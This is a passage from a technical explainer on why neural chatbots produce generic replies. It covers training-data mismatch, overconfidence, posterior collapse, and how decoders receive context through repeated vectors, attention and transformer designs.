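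Both systems used GRUs with attention. At every word, the decoder received a new weighted summary of the input, which went into both its recurrent state and the layer that predicts the word. The program chose its output by beam search with a beam width of 12.

| Training data | Length (% of human text) | Word rarity | Word entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81 | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
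| Translation, unshuffled | 99 | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 98 | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 97 | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 93 | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74 | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.02 |

Word rarity here is the average of −log p(w), where p(w) is the word's share of the training text, so a lower figure means more common words. The chatbot's replies were shorter than the human ones and used more common words, with a rarity of 8.79 in the film scripts. The unshuffled translations nearly matched the human text on every measure except BLEU, which measures overlap with one particular translation. As the shuffling increased, the translations became shorter and less varied, and used more common words.

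The effect is small until the last step, and the example of the 1,000 people suggests why. With 75 percent of the pairs shuffled, the correct translations of a sentence still share about a quarter of the probability, while the rest is spread over millions of unrelated sentences. The most probable output is therefore still a translation. The English sentence carries no information about the German one only when every pair is shuffled. An ideal model would then give the same German sentence for every input, and the fall in entropy to 4.46 suggests that the real model came close to this. Dialogue differs from both cases because its loosely matched replies include a few stock phrases that recur thousands of times. Shuffled news and parliamentary text has few such phrases, so the table does not measure how loosely film replies match their messages.

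The experiment shows that mismatched data are enough to produce short, uninformative output, even when the decoder has access to its input at every word. It doesn't show that gates contribute nothing, because Wei and colleagues didn't train a decoder that receives the context only at the start for comparison on the same data. Their comparison of dialogue with translation is also less controlled than the shuffling, because the translation system had 26 times as many training pairs. They claim only that the mismatch "could be one reason" for the problem.

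Shi, Knight and Yuret found in 2016 that a translation network's state records its position in the sentence, which helps the network stop at the right length. Wei and colleagues tested for this by fitting a linear regression that predicts the position from the state, where an R² of 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means none. In ordinary translation, R² was 0.97 for the encoder and 0.87 for the decoder, compared with 0.51 and 0.17 in dialogue. Partially shuffling the translation pairs lowered R², to 0.86 and 0.66 with 75 percent of the pairs shuffled. But with full shuffling it rose again, to 0.99 and 0.85, and Wei and colleagues say they have no good explanation. If the fully shuffled system wrote nearly the same sentence each time, each position would have its own recognisable decoder state, which might explain the decoder's figure but not the encoder's.

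### Overconfident models

Jiang and de Rijke question whether the network's probabilities are right. They suggest that chatbots are overconfident, putting nearly all the probability for the next word on a few candidates when the data don't justify it. To illustrate, they gave the same message to two networks, one without attention and one with it, and plotted the ten highest probabilities at each word of the reply. In both networks the top probability tended to rise as the reply went on. Jiang and de Rijke call this a snowball effect, in which one bad choice leads to a more confident bad choice. The network without attention began to repeat itself, and the one with attention ended on the irrelevant word "overlapping".

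They also accept that the input's influence weakens with each step, so their account is compatible with the erasure argument. The plots cover only one message, so they are weak evidence for either. Rising confidence is also normal within a sentence, because the word after "I don't" is easier to guess than the first word. Showing overconfidence requires comparing the probabilities with how often the words are correct. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) made this comparison for translation models and found that their probabilities were generally accurate. Where the models erred, they spread the probability too widely. Dialogue models might behave differently.

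In *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019), Jiang, Ren and colleagues counted the opening words of replies from a network with attention. "I" opened 14 percent of the replies in the training data but 72 to 74 percent of the network's replies. The words "'m" and "not" each made up about 5 percent of the network's output, against 1 percent of the training text. They conclude that the network has overfitted to frequent words, because these words contribute most to the total training penalty.

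The counts don't establish overconfidence, because the program decoded greedily. A perfect model might give "I" a probability of 0.14 after almost any message and give every other opening word a lower probability. Greedy decoding would then begin almost every reply with "I". Some of the jump from 14 to over 70 percent must therefore come from always taking the top word, and the counts can't show how much comes from overconfidence.

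Changing the network's confidence is a more direct test. Jiang and de Rijke had proposed a confidence penalty, which they did not try out:

loss = −log p(y_t) − β H

H is the entropy of the network's probabilities for the next word, which is high when many words are possible. The second term penalizes low entropy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues tested it on film subtitles, where distinct-1 rose from 0.027 to 0.042, but training the original network further in smaller batches had already raised it to 0.036. On Twitter conversations the penalty made almost no difference, with distinct-1 rising from 0.059 to 0.060. Reducing the weight of words that the network overuses worked better. On Twitter, distinct-2 rose from 0.18 to 0.24, and judges preferred the new replies in 39 percent of comparisons and the original network's in 22 percent. Too much weight on common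 words is therefore part of the problem, whether or not it should be called overconfidence.

### Removing generic pairs from the data

If the data cause generic replies, better data should reduce them. Csaky and colleagues tested this by deleting part of the training set. For each reply t they calculated the entropy of the messages that come before it:

H(t) = −Σ p(s_i | t) log₂ p(s_i | t)

where p(s_i | t) is the share of t's appearances that follow message s_i. A reply that follows only one message has an entropy of 0. A reply that follows eight different messages once each has an entropy of 3. They scored messages in the same way by the replies that follow them, so that "What did you do today?" scores high and "What color is the sky?" scores low. In DailyDialog they deleted pairs with a score above 1 and trained a transformer on what was left. All versions faced the same unfiltered test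 set.

| Pairs deleted | Share of data | Reply length in words | Word rarity | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.6 | 7.30 | 0.029 |
| Open-ended messages | 5.6% | 9.4 | 7.19 | 0.026 |
| Generic replies | 7.0% | 10.9 | 7.67 | 0.027 |
| Both | 12.2% | 9.8 | 7.44 | 0.025 |

Human replies in the test set averaged 14.1 words and a rarity of 8.39. Deleting 7 percent of the pairs closed about two fifths of the gap with human replies in length and a third of the gap in rarity. It also improved the scores for similarity to the message and to the human reply. Distinct-1 fell slightly, but it tends to fall when replies get longer.

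Csaky and colleagues found that generic replies caused more trouble than open-ended messages, the opposite of what they had expected. Deleting open-ended messages made the replies longer but their words slightly more common. This is what we would expect from the example of the 1,000 people. If we remove the thirty who said "I don't know", only specific replies remain, but "I don't know" is still the most frequent answer to the remaining open-ended questions if we remove only some of those questions.

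The improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. When Csaky and colleagues trained the unfiltered network for 150 epochs, well after it began to overfit, its replies reached 11.5 words and a rarity of 7.98, better than the best filtered network at the usual stopping point. Some of that gain may come from memorised replies, because many test messages also occur in the training set. On noisier data the filter had mixed effects. With generic replies deleted, the average reply grew from 8.1 to 12.0 words on film scripts and from 20.6 to 29.0 on Twitter, where people's replies averaged only 14.0, but the words became more common in both cases. No human judges rated any of these replies.

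### How a decoder learns to ignore its input

The example of the 1,000 people assumes a model that has learned everything it can from the data. A real network may also fail to learn how the reply depends on the message, because it can predict most words in the reply without using the message.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an untrained network gives "know" a probability of 0.0001. Learning that "know" often follows "I don't" raises the probability to 0.3 and lowers the training penalty for that word from 9.2 to 1.2. Taking the message into account would raise the probability only to 0.31 and lower the penalty by another 0.03. Training changes the weights most where the penalty falls fastest, so the network learns the language first. The connection to the message provides a much weaker signal, which the randomness of training can easily obscure.

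In general, the average saving from reading the message x at word t is

H(y_t | y_<t) − H(y_t | y_<t, x)

where H is the uncertainty about the next word, given the prefix alone in the first term and the prefix and message in the second. In translation the difference is large, because the source sentence largely settles what comes next. In dialogue it is often close to zero. It is rarely exactly zero, so a network with unlimited data and perfect training would still use the message. This makes neglect of the input a failure of learning, whereas the preference for "I don't know" in the earlier example survives perfect learning.

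*The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) describes such inputs as "explained away" by highly predictive prefixes. The phrase comes from reasoning about causes. If a wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler, seeing the sprinkler on makes rain less likely. *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) applies this to text, where the prefix and the input both help to explain the next word. Once the prefix explains it, little is left for the input to explain. According to the thesis, networks with attention have the same tendency, which in translation can produce a fluent sentence that fails to convey the original.

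Stories are an extreme case, because their prefixes are long. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) collected 303,358 stories from an online forum where people write in response to short prompts. The prompts averaged 28 words and the stories 734. Fan and colleagues report that encoder-decoder networks ignored the prompt, even with attention at every layer of the decoder, because the links between neighbouring words were easier to learn than the subtler links between prompt and story. The networks probably made some use of the prompt, since the basic network with access to it had a perplexity of 45.5, compared with 54.8 for a similar language model without it, although the two also differed in other ways.

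To remedy this, they trained a second network on top of a finished one. Since the first network already handled ordinary word patterns, the second could reduce the penalty only by learning what the first had missed. In a sample story, the first network supplied mostly common words and punctuation, while the second supplied words such as "horned" and "robe". Human judges matched stories to their prompts 7 percentage points more accurately than before. Averaging two separately trained networks did not produce this gain, so size alone did not explain it.

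More training data may make a model depend on its input without a special design. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019) compared Fan and colleagues' combined network with GPT-2, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of web pages. One test checks whether a model gives a story a higher probability after its own prompt than after nine others. GPT-2 depended on the prompt much more strongly, although it had no mechanism designed for this. So likelihood training on text does not always produce a model that neglects its input.

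### Posterior collapse

Researchers met an extreme form of the problem in variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder for text reads a sentence and turns it into a range of possible values for a latent variable z, which is a short list of numbers. It draws one value from this range, and the decoder tries to rebuild the sentence from it. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

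The first term rewards reconstructing the sentence x accurately. The second is a penalty that measures how far the distribution for this sentence, q(z | x), is from a standard distribution, p(z), that is the same for all sentences. If the penalty is zero, z contains no information about the sentence.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that the KL divergence term fell to zero in nearly all straightforward training runs. The decoder ignored the latent variable z and predicted each word only from the words before it, as an ordinary language model does. Other researchers call this posterior collapse. Once the decoder stops using z, almost no training signal reaches the encoder, so it cannot learn to make z useful again.

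Bowman and colleagues then removed the prefix, so the decoder could not see any earlier words. The penalty for information in z rose from 2 to 15, and z improved the decoder's predictions considerably. With the prefix available, z had brought no overall gain. They also tried milder measures, such as hiding a random part of the prefix during training and introducing the penalty gradually. Zhao and colleagues also trained their chatbot to predict which words the reply contained, regardless of order, from z and the context. The network can't use the prefix for this task, so z has to carry information about the whole reply.

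The two milder measures fail in some chatbots. Park, Cho and Kim (2018), in *A Hierarchical Latent Structure for Variational Conversation Modeling*, used both when training a dialogue model with a latent variable on film scripts, and the KL term still fell to zero. Hiding half or three quarters of the prefix only slowed the collapse. Park and colleagues attribute it to the data as well as the strength of the decoder. They argue that because each context in the training set has only one reply or very few, the network can memorise which reply follows which context, so the decoder relies heavily on the context and neglects the latent variable.

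The parallel with ordinary chatbots is limited because training penalizes a variational autoencoder for every bit of information it puts into z, but doesn't penalize an encoder-decoder chatbot for using its context vector. The chatbot should therefore learn to use the context even if it helps only slightly. Still, one of Bowman and colleagues' side experiments is relevant to designs that repeat the context at each word. They supplied z to the decoder with every input word, instead of only at the start, and noticed little difference in the model's performance.

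## Feeding the conversation into the decoder at every step

Before encoder-decoder networks were used for chatbots, researchers were already building decoders that receive the context again at each word. The designs differ in what the decoder receives, which can be one fixed vector or a new summary for each word, and in where this input enters the network. The entry point matters for Ludwig's argument because context has to pass through the gates to enter the recurrent state, but bypasses them if it goes directly to the layer that scores words.

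### A fixed vector repeated at each word

Cho and colleagues described a decoder of this kind in June 2014, so initial-state conditioning was never the only standard design. With v for the context vector and x_t for the embedding of the word just written, their decoder computes

h_0 = tanh(A v)

h̃_t = tanh(W x_t + r_t · (U h_(t−1) + C v))

h_t = z_t · h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) · h̃_t

o_t = O_h h_t + O_y y_(t−1) + O_v v

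The capital letters are matrices of learned weights, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. The first three lines are the GRU with v added, and both gates, z_t and r_t, also take v as input. The last line is the output layer, whose result passes through one more layer before the softmax. The context vector v therefore enters the starting state, both gates, the candidate and the output layer.

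With an update gate of 0.9, the starting state still shrinks to 12 percent of the decoder state after twenty words. The other 88 percent consists of candidate states, each computed with v as an input, so the decoder keeps adding information from the message as the gates shrink what it added earlier. The reset gate r_t can block this input because it multiplies C v along with the old state, but no gate acts on the term O_v v in the output layer.

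Cho and colleagues added their network's scores to an existing English-French translation system, and its BLEU score rose from 33.3 to 33.9. They didn't train a version that received v only at the start, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from supplying v at every step. The network also scored only short phrases, which gave the influence of v little time to fade.

Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, brought the repeated vector to dialogue. Their first dynamic-context generative model, DCGM-I, uses a simple recurrent network with no gates and adds one term to its formula:

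h_t = σ(W h_(t−1) + U x_t + v)

The function σ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector v is the same at every word. Sordoni and colleagues give two reasons for this. It forces the encoder to produce a summary general enough to help with every word of the reply, and it helps the decoder remember the context during long replies. Their output layer takes only h_t as input, unlike Cho and colleagues', so the context can reach it only through the state.

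The encoder here counts the words in the conversation, ignoring their order, and passes the counts through several non-recurrent layers. The middle layer is narrow so that contexts calling for similar replies end up with similar vectors. DCGM-I counts the words of the latest message and the turn before it together, so the words the user has just typed are not distinguished from the earlier ones. DCGM-II counts the two separately and joins the results.

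Sordoni and colleagues trained both models on 4 million three-turn exchanges from Twitter. They used the networks to help rank lists of up to 1,000 candidate replies, not to write replies. The candidates came from either a phrase-based translation system or a store of human-written replies.

| Ranking method | BLEU, translated candidates | BLEU, retrieved candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate system's own scores plus word matching | 3.98 | 3.41 |
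| One recurrent network over the joined text | 4.13 | 2.85 |
| DCGM-I | 4.26 | 3.36 |
| DCGM-II | 4.11 | 3.37 |
| DCGM-I plus word matching | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| DCGM-II plus word matching | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Word matching here means counting the words and phrases that a candidate shares with the conversation. Human replies scored 6.08 on the same scale.

Comparing the second row with the DCGMs comes close to testing whether feeding the context at every step works better than feeding it once. The network in that row reads the earlier turn, the message and the reply as one long sentence, so the conversation reaches the later words of the reply only through the recurrent state. On the translated candidates it did about as well as the DCGMs. Sordoni and colleagues suggest that these candidates were too alike to separate the models, and that much of the gain came from better fluency. The retrieved candidates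 were written by people and already fluent, so a ranking method could improve on them only by matching the context. On these candidates, feeding the context vector at every step did clearly better, at 3.36 against 2.85. The comparison is imperfect because the DCGMs also have a separate encoder, and a network without gates is the kind most likely to lose a distant message.

Human judges preferred DCGM-II with word matching to the two baselines in the first row, by 1.5 points on the translated candidates and 2.3 on the retrieved ones. They preferred real human replies to the translation baseline by 13.6 points. The best system's replies still "tend to be generic or commonplace", and the longer ones often contradict themselves or the conversation. Some of these faults must come from the candidate lists, because a ranking method can only choose among the candidates on them.

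### Persona vectors

A decoder can also receive something other than the message at each step. In 2016 much the same group that had measured generic replies on film subtitles turned to another fault of their chatbots, inconsistency. One network told users that it lived in Los Angeles, then in Madrid, then in England. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, gave each speaker in the training data a vector s and fed it into the decoder's LSTM at every word. The three gates and the new content all depend on it:

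i_t, f_t, o_t = σ(W [h_(t−1), x_t, s])

g_t = tanh(W [h_(t−1), x_t, s])

The square brackets join the three lists end to end, and each gate has its own rows of W. The formula for the cell state stays the same. Training adjusts each speaker's vector to help predict that person's replies, without labels for age or home town. People who talk alike therefore get similar vectors, and the network can predict that a speaker who sounds British lives in Britain. The decoder receives the message only through its initial state, but it receives the speaker's vector at every step.

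Li and colleagues trained the model on 25 million exchanges involving 74,003 Twitter users. Perplexity fell from 47.2 to 42.2, and BLEU rose from 0.92 to 1.12. The ordinary network answered the question "What company do you work for?" with "I work for a company." The persona model, using the vectors of ten randomly chosen users, gave answers such as "I work in retail" and "I work at a gas station", although one user's vector still produced "I don't know" and another's produced "I work for a company."

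The improvement may have nothing to do with gates. A question about someone's employer has thousands of good answers across Twitter but very few for one person, so the explanation from dialogue data also predicts fewer stock replies here. Li and colleagues didn't test whether feeding the vector at every step helped, which would require a comparison with feeding the same vector only at the start.

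Feeding the vector to the decoder at every step did not guarantee that the decoder would use it consistently. Judges compared pairs of answers to related questions and, excluding ties, found the persona model at least somewhat more consistent than the ordinary network in 57 percent of cases. One simulated user said their major was business, then said psychology when asked what they had studied in college.

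### What a repeated vector leaves unsolved

A repeated vector still has to hold the whole message. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was why translation networks failed on long sentences. They compared Cho and colleagues' network with a new one that used attention, training each for about five days on the same English and French text.

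| Network | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated vector | 30 words | 13.9 | 24.2 |
| Attention | 30 words | 21.5 | 31.4 |
| Repeated vector | 50 words | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| Attention | 50 words | 26.8 | 34.2 |

The repeated-vector network got much worse as sentences grew longer. The attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at that length. In one example, a long sentence defines a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The repeated-vector network translated the first half correctly, then strayed from the original meaning and ended with a phrase meaning "based on his state of health". In another example, its translation started to go wrong after about 30 words.

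When a text starts well and then drifts, the drift by itself is poor evidence that a forget gate erased the input. This decoder's translations drifted even though it received the context vector at every word, both in its state and in its output layer. A likelier cause is that the encoder could not fit a long sentence into 1,000 numbers, or that the decoder could not find the untranslated part among them. The two networks also differed in that only the attention network's encoder read the sentence in both directions. Chat messages are mostly much shorter than these sentences, so the limited size of the vector should hurt a chatbot less.

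A second difficulty is that the state mixes the context with the prefix. Cho and colleagues' formula for the candidate adds the contributions of the latest word, the old state and the context vector, then applies tanh to the sum. Suppose the context contributes 0.5 to one entry. If the other contributions cancel out, the context raises the entry from 0 to 0.46. If they already add up to 3, it raises the entry only from 0.995 to 0.998, which is almost no difference. Ludwig's model avoids this by late merging, which keeps the context out of the recurrent network.

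### One step of attention

Attention keeps the encoder's states for all the words of the message and combines them afresh for each word of the reply. In Bahdanau and colleagues' network the encoder produces one vector m_j for each input word, made from a forward and a backward reading of the sentence, so that it describes the word together with its surroundings. For output word t, the decoder then computes

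e_tj = b · tanh(W h_(t−1) + U m_j)

a_tj = exp(e_tj) / Σ_k exp(e_tk)

v_t = Σ_j a_tj m_j

h_t = f(h_(t−1), y_(t−1), v_t)

The first line uses a small network to score how relevant input word j is, given the decoder's current state. The second turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The third forms the weighted sum v_t, and the fourth uses it to update the decoder state. The vector v_t also goes into the output layer, as v does in Cho and colleagues' design.

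Suppose someone types "I love Lisbon" and the reply so far is "when were you in". The figures below are invented, and each vector has two numbers instead of the 2,000 in the real ones.

| Word in the message | Vector m_j | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.042 |
| love | (−0.3, 0.6) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.114 |
| Lisbon | (0.9, −0.8) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.844 |

The exponentials add up to 23.8, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The first entry of v_t is 0.042 × 0.5 + 0.114 × (−0.3) + 0.844 × 0.9 = 0.75. The second entry, computed the same way, is −0.60. So v_t is (0.75, −0.60), which is close to the vector for "Lisbon".

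The output layer then scores each word in the vocabulary, which here has only three words. The decoder state and the previous word favour "town", because "when were you in town" is a common phrase. The layer also multiplies v_t by learned weights for each word. For "Lisbon" the weights are 2 and −1, so this adds 2 × 0.75 + (−1) × (−0.60) = 2.1 to its score.

| Next word | Score from state and previous word | Added by v_t | Total | Probability |
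|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 0.71 |
| town | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| bed | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Without the contribution from v_t, "town" would have had a probability of 0.58 and "Lisbon" 0.21. If v_t had been a plain average of the three message vectors, "town" would still have been more likely, at 0.51 to 0.35. A network trained with a fixed vector would learn other weights to suit it, so the plain-average figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its benefit. In the real network, v_t also changes the decoder state, and there is another layer before the softmax. The state is different at the next word, so the scores and weights change too.

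The vectors m_j are stored outside the decoder's state, so its forget gates cannot erase them. But the scores depend on h_(t−1), so what the decoder retrieves still depends on its state. In translation, the state has the fairly clear job of indicating which part of the sentence comes next. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for several sentences and found that they mostly followed the diagonal, from the first word of the source to the last. A reply has no such correspondence with its message, and when the prefix already predicts the next word, sharpening the weights would do little to reduce the training loss.

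### Global and local summaries in a chatbot

In *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, Shang, Lu and Li (2015) compared the repeated vector with attention in dialogue. They took 4.4 million pairs of posts and comments from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, with about 20 different comments per post. They removed trivial comments such as "wow" before training.

All three versions of their network use a GRU decoder that receives a context vector v_t at every word, in both the state and the output layer. With n words in the post, the versions differ only in how they form it:

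global: v_t = m_n

local: v_t = Σ_j a_tj m_j

combined: v_t = Σ_j a_tj [m_j, m′_n]

The global version repeats the encoder's last state at every step, as Cho and colleagues do, and the local version uses Bahdanau and colleagues' attention. The combined version has two encoders and attaches the last state of one, m′_n, to every state of the other. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the m′_n half of v_t stays constant while the other half changes from word to word. When Shang and colleagues trained both encoders together from scratch, the network tended to make little use of the global one, so they trained the two simpler versions first and initialized the combined version with their parameters.

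Five experienced Weibo users rated the replies to 110 new posts. A suitable reply scored 2, a neutral one 1 and an unsuitable one 0.

| System | Suitable | Neutral | Unsuitable | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 34.0% | 28.9% | 37.1% | 0.969 |
| Local | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 1.065 |
| Combined | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% | 1.156 |
| Retrieval | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 0.984 |

The differences between the three networks are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.02 for local against global, 0.03 for combined against local, and 0.0001 for combined against global. The raters agreed with one another only fairly well. The combined network also had more parameters and was trained for longer, which may account for part of its lead.

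The middle column matters most for generic replies, because raters were told to label a reply neutral if it was general or if it fitted only in a particular situation. Moving from a fixed vector to attention cut the share of unsuitable replies by 7.6 points, but raised the share of neutral replies by 5.6 points and of suitable ones by only 2. Attention made irrelevant or illogical replies less common. It may not have made replies less generic, but the ratings can't show this either way because the neutral label covers two kinds of reply. Shang and colleagues note that their networks "tend to make general response" and seldom mention details such as names and dates. One user had written, in translation, "High fever attacks me every New Year's Day". The global version advised resting more to boost the immune system, while the combined version, which had the highest ratings overall, wished the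 user a speedy recovery.

They also searched the combined network with a beam of 500 and kept the best reply for each possible first word. For a post about the first day of being a vegetarian, the replies included encouragement to keep up the diet, a doubtful question about it and an advertisement for a health account. The usual search for a single best reply would have output only one of them.

### Attention that includes the reply

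Shang and colleagues' attention covers only the user's post. Mei, Bansal and Walter (2016), in *Coherent Dialogue with Attention-based Language Models*, widened it to the whole conversation so far, including the words of the reply already written. They dropped the separate encoder. One recurrent network reads the dialogue as a single text and continues it, and at each word it looks back over every earlier word:

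h_t = f(h_(t−1), w_(t−1))

v_t = Σ_i a_ti r_i, for i from 0 to t − 1

o_t = O_h h_t + O_v v_t

Here w_(t−1) is the previous word of the dialogue, whoever wrote it, and r_i joins the embedding of word i to the network's state at that word. The weights a_ti come from the same kind of scoring network as before. The sum gains one term with each word. The embedding in r_i preserves the word's identity, however much the recurrent state has changed since. The vector v_t enters only the output layer, so it never mixes with the recurrent state.

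Mei and colleagues tested the design on three-turn film dialogues and on Ubuntu Troubleshoot, a collection of technical help chats. For the help chats, they also measured how often each model picked the true next utterance from ten candidates. Random guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time.

| Model | Perplexity, help chats | True reply ranked first | True reply in top two |
|---|---|---|---|
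| Simple recurrent network | 56.2 | 11% | 22% |
| LSTM | 54.9 | 12% | 22% |
| LSTM with topic information | 51.1 | 13% | 24% |
| Simple recurrent network with attention | 45.4 | 17% | 30% |

In the first two rows, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM were almost equally bad at recognising the true reply, hardly better than chance. Attention improved the simple network far more than LSTM gates did, although 17 percent is still a low score.

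The replies also became more varied. Distinct-1 rose from 0.0004 to 0.0028 on the film dialogues and from 0.0007 to 0.0104 on the help chats. These values are small partly because the test sets are large, but both models were tested on the same sets. In a small human evaluation, one annotator judged which of two replies stayed closer to the conversation's topic. On 100 film dialogues, the annotator chose the attention model 46 times and the plain network 6 times, and saw no difference in the rest. On the help chats, the figures were 21 and 5. In one printed example, a character said "but i was going to buy it for myself". The plain network continued the scene with the generic "i don't know", and the attention model with "i'd like to buy you a drink."

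This supports the view that access to the conversation matters, because both networks learned from the same dialogues by likelihood training. But the support is weaker than the sevenfold rise in distinct-1 suggests, because Mei and colleagues compared the variety of replies only with that of a simple recurrent network, not the gated kind that most chatbots used. Attention also doesn't reliably prevent dull replies, since Wei and colleagues' film chatbot used attention and still gave them.

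Mei and colleagues also argue that a single network reading the whole dialogue suits conversation better than an encoder-decoder pair. Without attention, the single network had a perplexity of 27.8 on the film dialogues and 56.2 on the help chats, compared with 35.1 and 104.6 for the pair. The single network gets more training from the same data because it learns from every utterance in a dialogue, while the pair learns to predict only the last one.

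### The Transformer

In all these designs, attention assists a recurrent network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and built a translation system, the transformer, from attention and ordinary feed-forward layers. Each lookup follows the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

This does the same thing as the worked example but computes the scores more simply. Each position that needs information supplies a query, which is a row of Q. Each position that can provide information supplies a key and a value, which are rows of K and V. The model computes each score by multiplying a query and a key entry by entry and adding the products, whereas Bahdanau and colleagues used a small network. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax gives nearly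 all the weight to one position, which would make training difficult.

If x is the vector for the latest word as it enters a decoder layer, the layer computes

a = x + SelfAttention(x, prefix)

b = a + CrossAttention(a, message)

output = b + FeedForward(b)

with a rescaling after each line that is left out here. In the first line, the word looks up the earlier words of the reply. In the second, its query goes to keys and values computed from the encoder's output, which is the message. The third processes the result further. The original decoder had six such layers, and each attention step ran eight lookups, called heads, in parallel. For every word it wrote, the decoder therefore consulted the message 48 times.

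This is a very thorough form of every-step conditioning, because the encoder's output stays the same as the reply grows and no gate scales it down. Vaswani and colleagues compared layers by the longest path a signal has to travel between two positions. The path grows with distance in a recurrent layer but is always one step in an attention layer. They expected shorter paths to make distant relationships easier to learn. They also noted that attention's weighted average blurs the positions it combines, and they used parallel heads to counteract this, since each head can concentrate on something different.

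"Attention Is All You Need" tested its models on translation, where the larger one scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. These scores don't directly measure performance in dialogue.

### Chatbots that consist only of a decoder

Most current chatbots have gone back to a single network that reads the whole dialogue, as in Mei and colleagues' design, but with transformer layers in place of recurrence. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen keep only the decoder, without cross-attention. The user's messages and the reply form one sequence. The model applies a single kind of attention to the whole sequence, with a mask that hides later words, so it can use anything earlier in the conversation when it generates each word.

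A chatbot that uses the whole conversation needs it as input at every turn. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) calculates how much computation this takes. If each exchange adds L tokens, the input at turn t is tL tokens long. Attention compares every token with every other, so processing the input takes on the order of (tL)² operations. Over T turns the total grows as T³L², so doubling the number of turns requires about eight times as much computation. Storing the keys and values from earlier turns avoids much of this repeated work.

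The attention weight on any single earlier turn also falls as a dialogue gets longer, until facts from the first turns receive almost none, according to *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026). The average weight must fall because the weights add up to 1, so a particular turn can keep its share only if its score rises far enough above the others. To hold half the weight against 10 positions with equal scores, a position needs a score higher than theirs by ln 10, or 2.3. Against 1,000 such positions, the difference must be 6.9. The paper's remedy is to train the model to copy the relevant earlier turn into its working text before it answers, which puts the fact among the most recent words.

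Unlike erasure by a gate, this thinning leaves the old turn stored in full, so the decoder can still retrieve it when generating a later word. However, the decoder may not use the conversation even when it is available at every word.

In an encoder-decoder transformer, cross-attention has a separate softmax over the message, so the attention weights on the message add up to 1 however long the reply becomes. In a decoder-only model, the message and the reply so far share one softmax. If every token in a 10-token message and a 90-token reply prefix had the same score, the message would get a tenth of the weight.

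*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained both on 1.6 trillion tokens of general text and then on a large collection of instructions with answers. After the first stage, the decoder-only models generally predicted text better for the same amount of computation and did much better on 13 sets of test questions and tasks. After the second stage, the encoder-decoder models had caught up and in some cases moved ahead, and they ran faster. Part of their advantage came from the encoder, in which each word of the input can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. When the researchers allowed this in the decoder-only models, those models improved greatly.

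They also examined where the attention went when the models processed texts of about 8,000 tokens, four times the training length. Self-attention in both types favoured the nearest tokens, while cross-attention returned to much the same subset of input tokens throughout the output. Such steady attention to the input would suit a chatbot meant to keep to the user's message. However, the plots average only eight texts, and Zhang and colleagues say the reason for the models' behaviour on long texts remains unclear. Their tests measure whether answers are correct, so they do not show which type gives fewer generic replies.

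Encoder-decoder models can share the pretraining advantage of decoder-only models, because developers can convert a pretrained decoder-only model into an encoder-decoder one. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) converted Google's Gemma 2 models into encoder-decoder pairs and trained them further. After finetuning, the pairs did substantially better than the originals while needing a similar amount of computation to run. The two halves can also differ in size. Joining an encoder of 9 billion parameters to a decoder of 2 billion improved results by more than 3 percent over a pair with 2 billion in each, so a developer can devote most of the computation to reading the input.

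*T5Gemma 2* (2025) continues this line with models of up to 4 billion parameters in each half. It brings the two designs closer together by merging the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one operation to save parameters, so a single lookup covers both the input and the reply so far. The encoder is still separate and can read the input in both directions. Training used sequences of only 16,000 tokens, but the models' performance improved on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

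## Ludwig's model, which keeps the conversation outside the recurrent network

Ludwig's 2017 chatbot has no attention. Like Cho and colleagues' decoder, it reuses one fixed context vector for every word of the reply, but its recurrent network reads only the prefix. The model combines the context vector with that network's output just before predicting the next word. Researchers have also used this design, called late merging, in image captioning, with a picture in place of the conversation.

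### From two utterances to the next word

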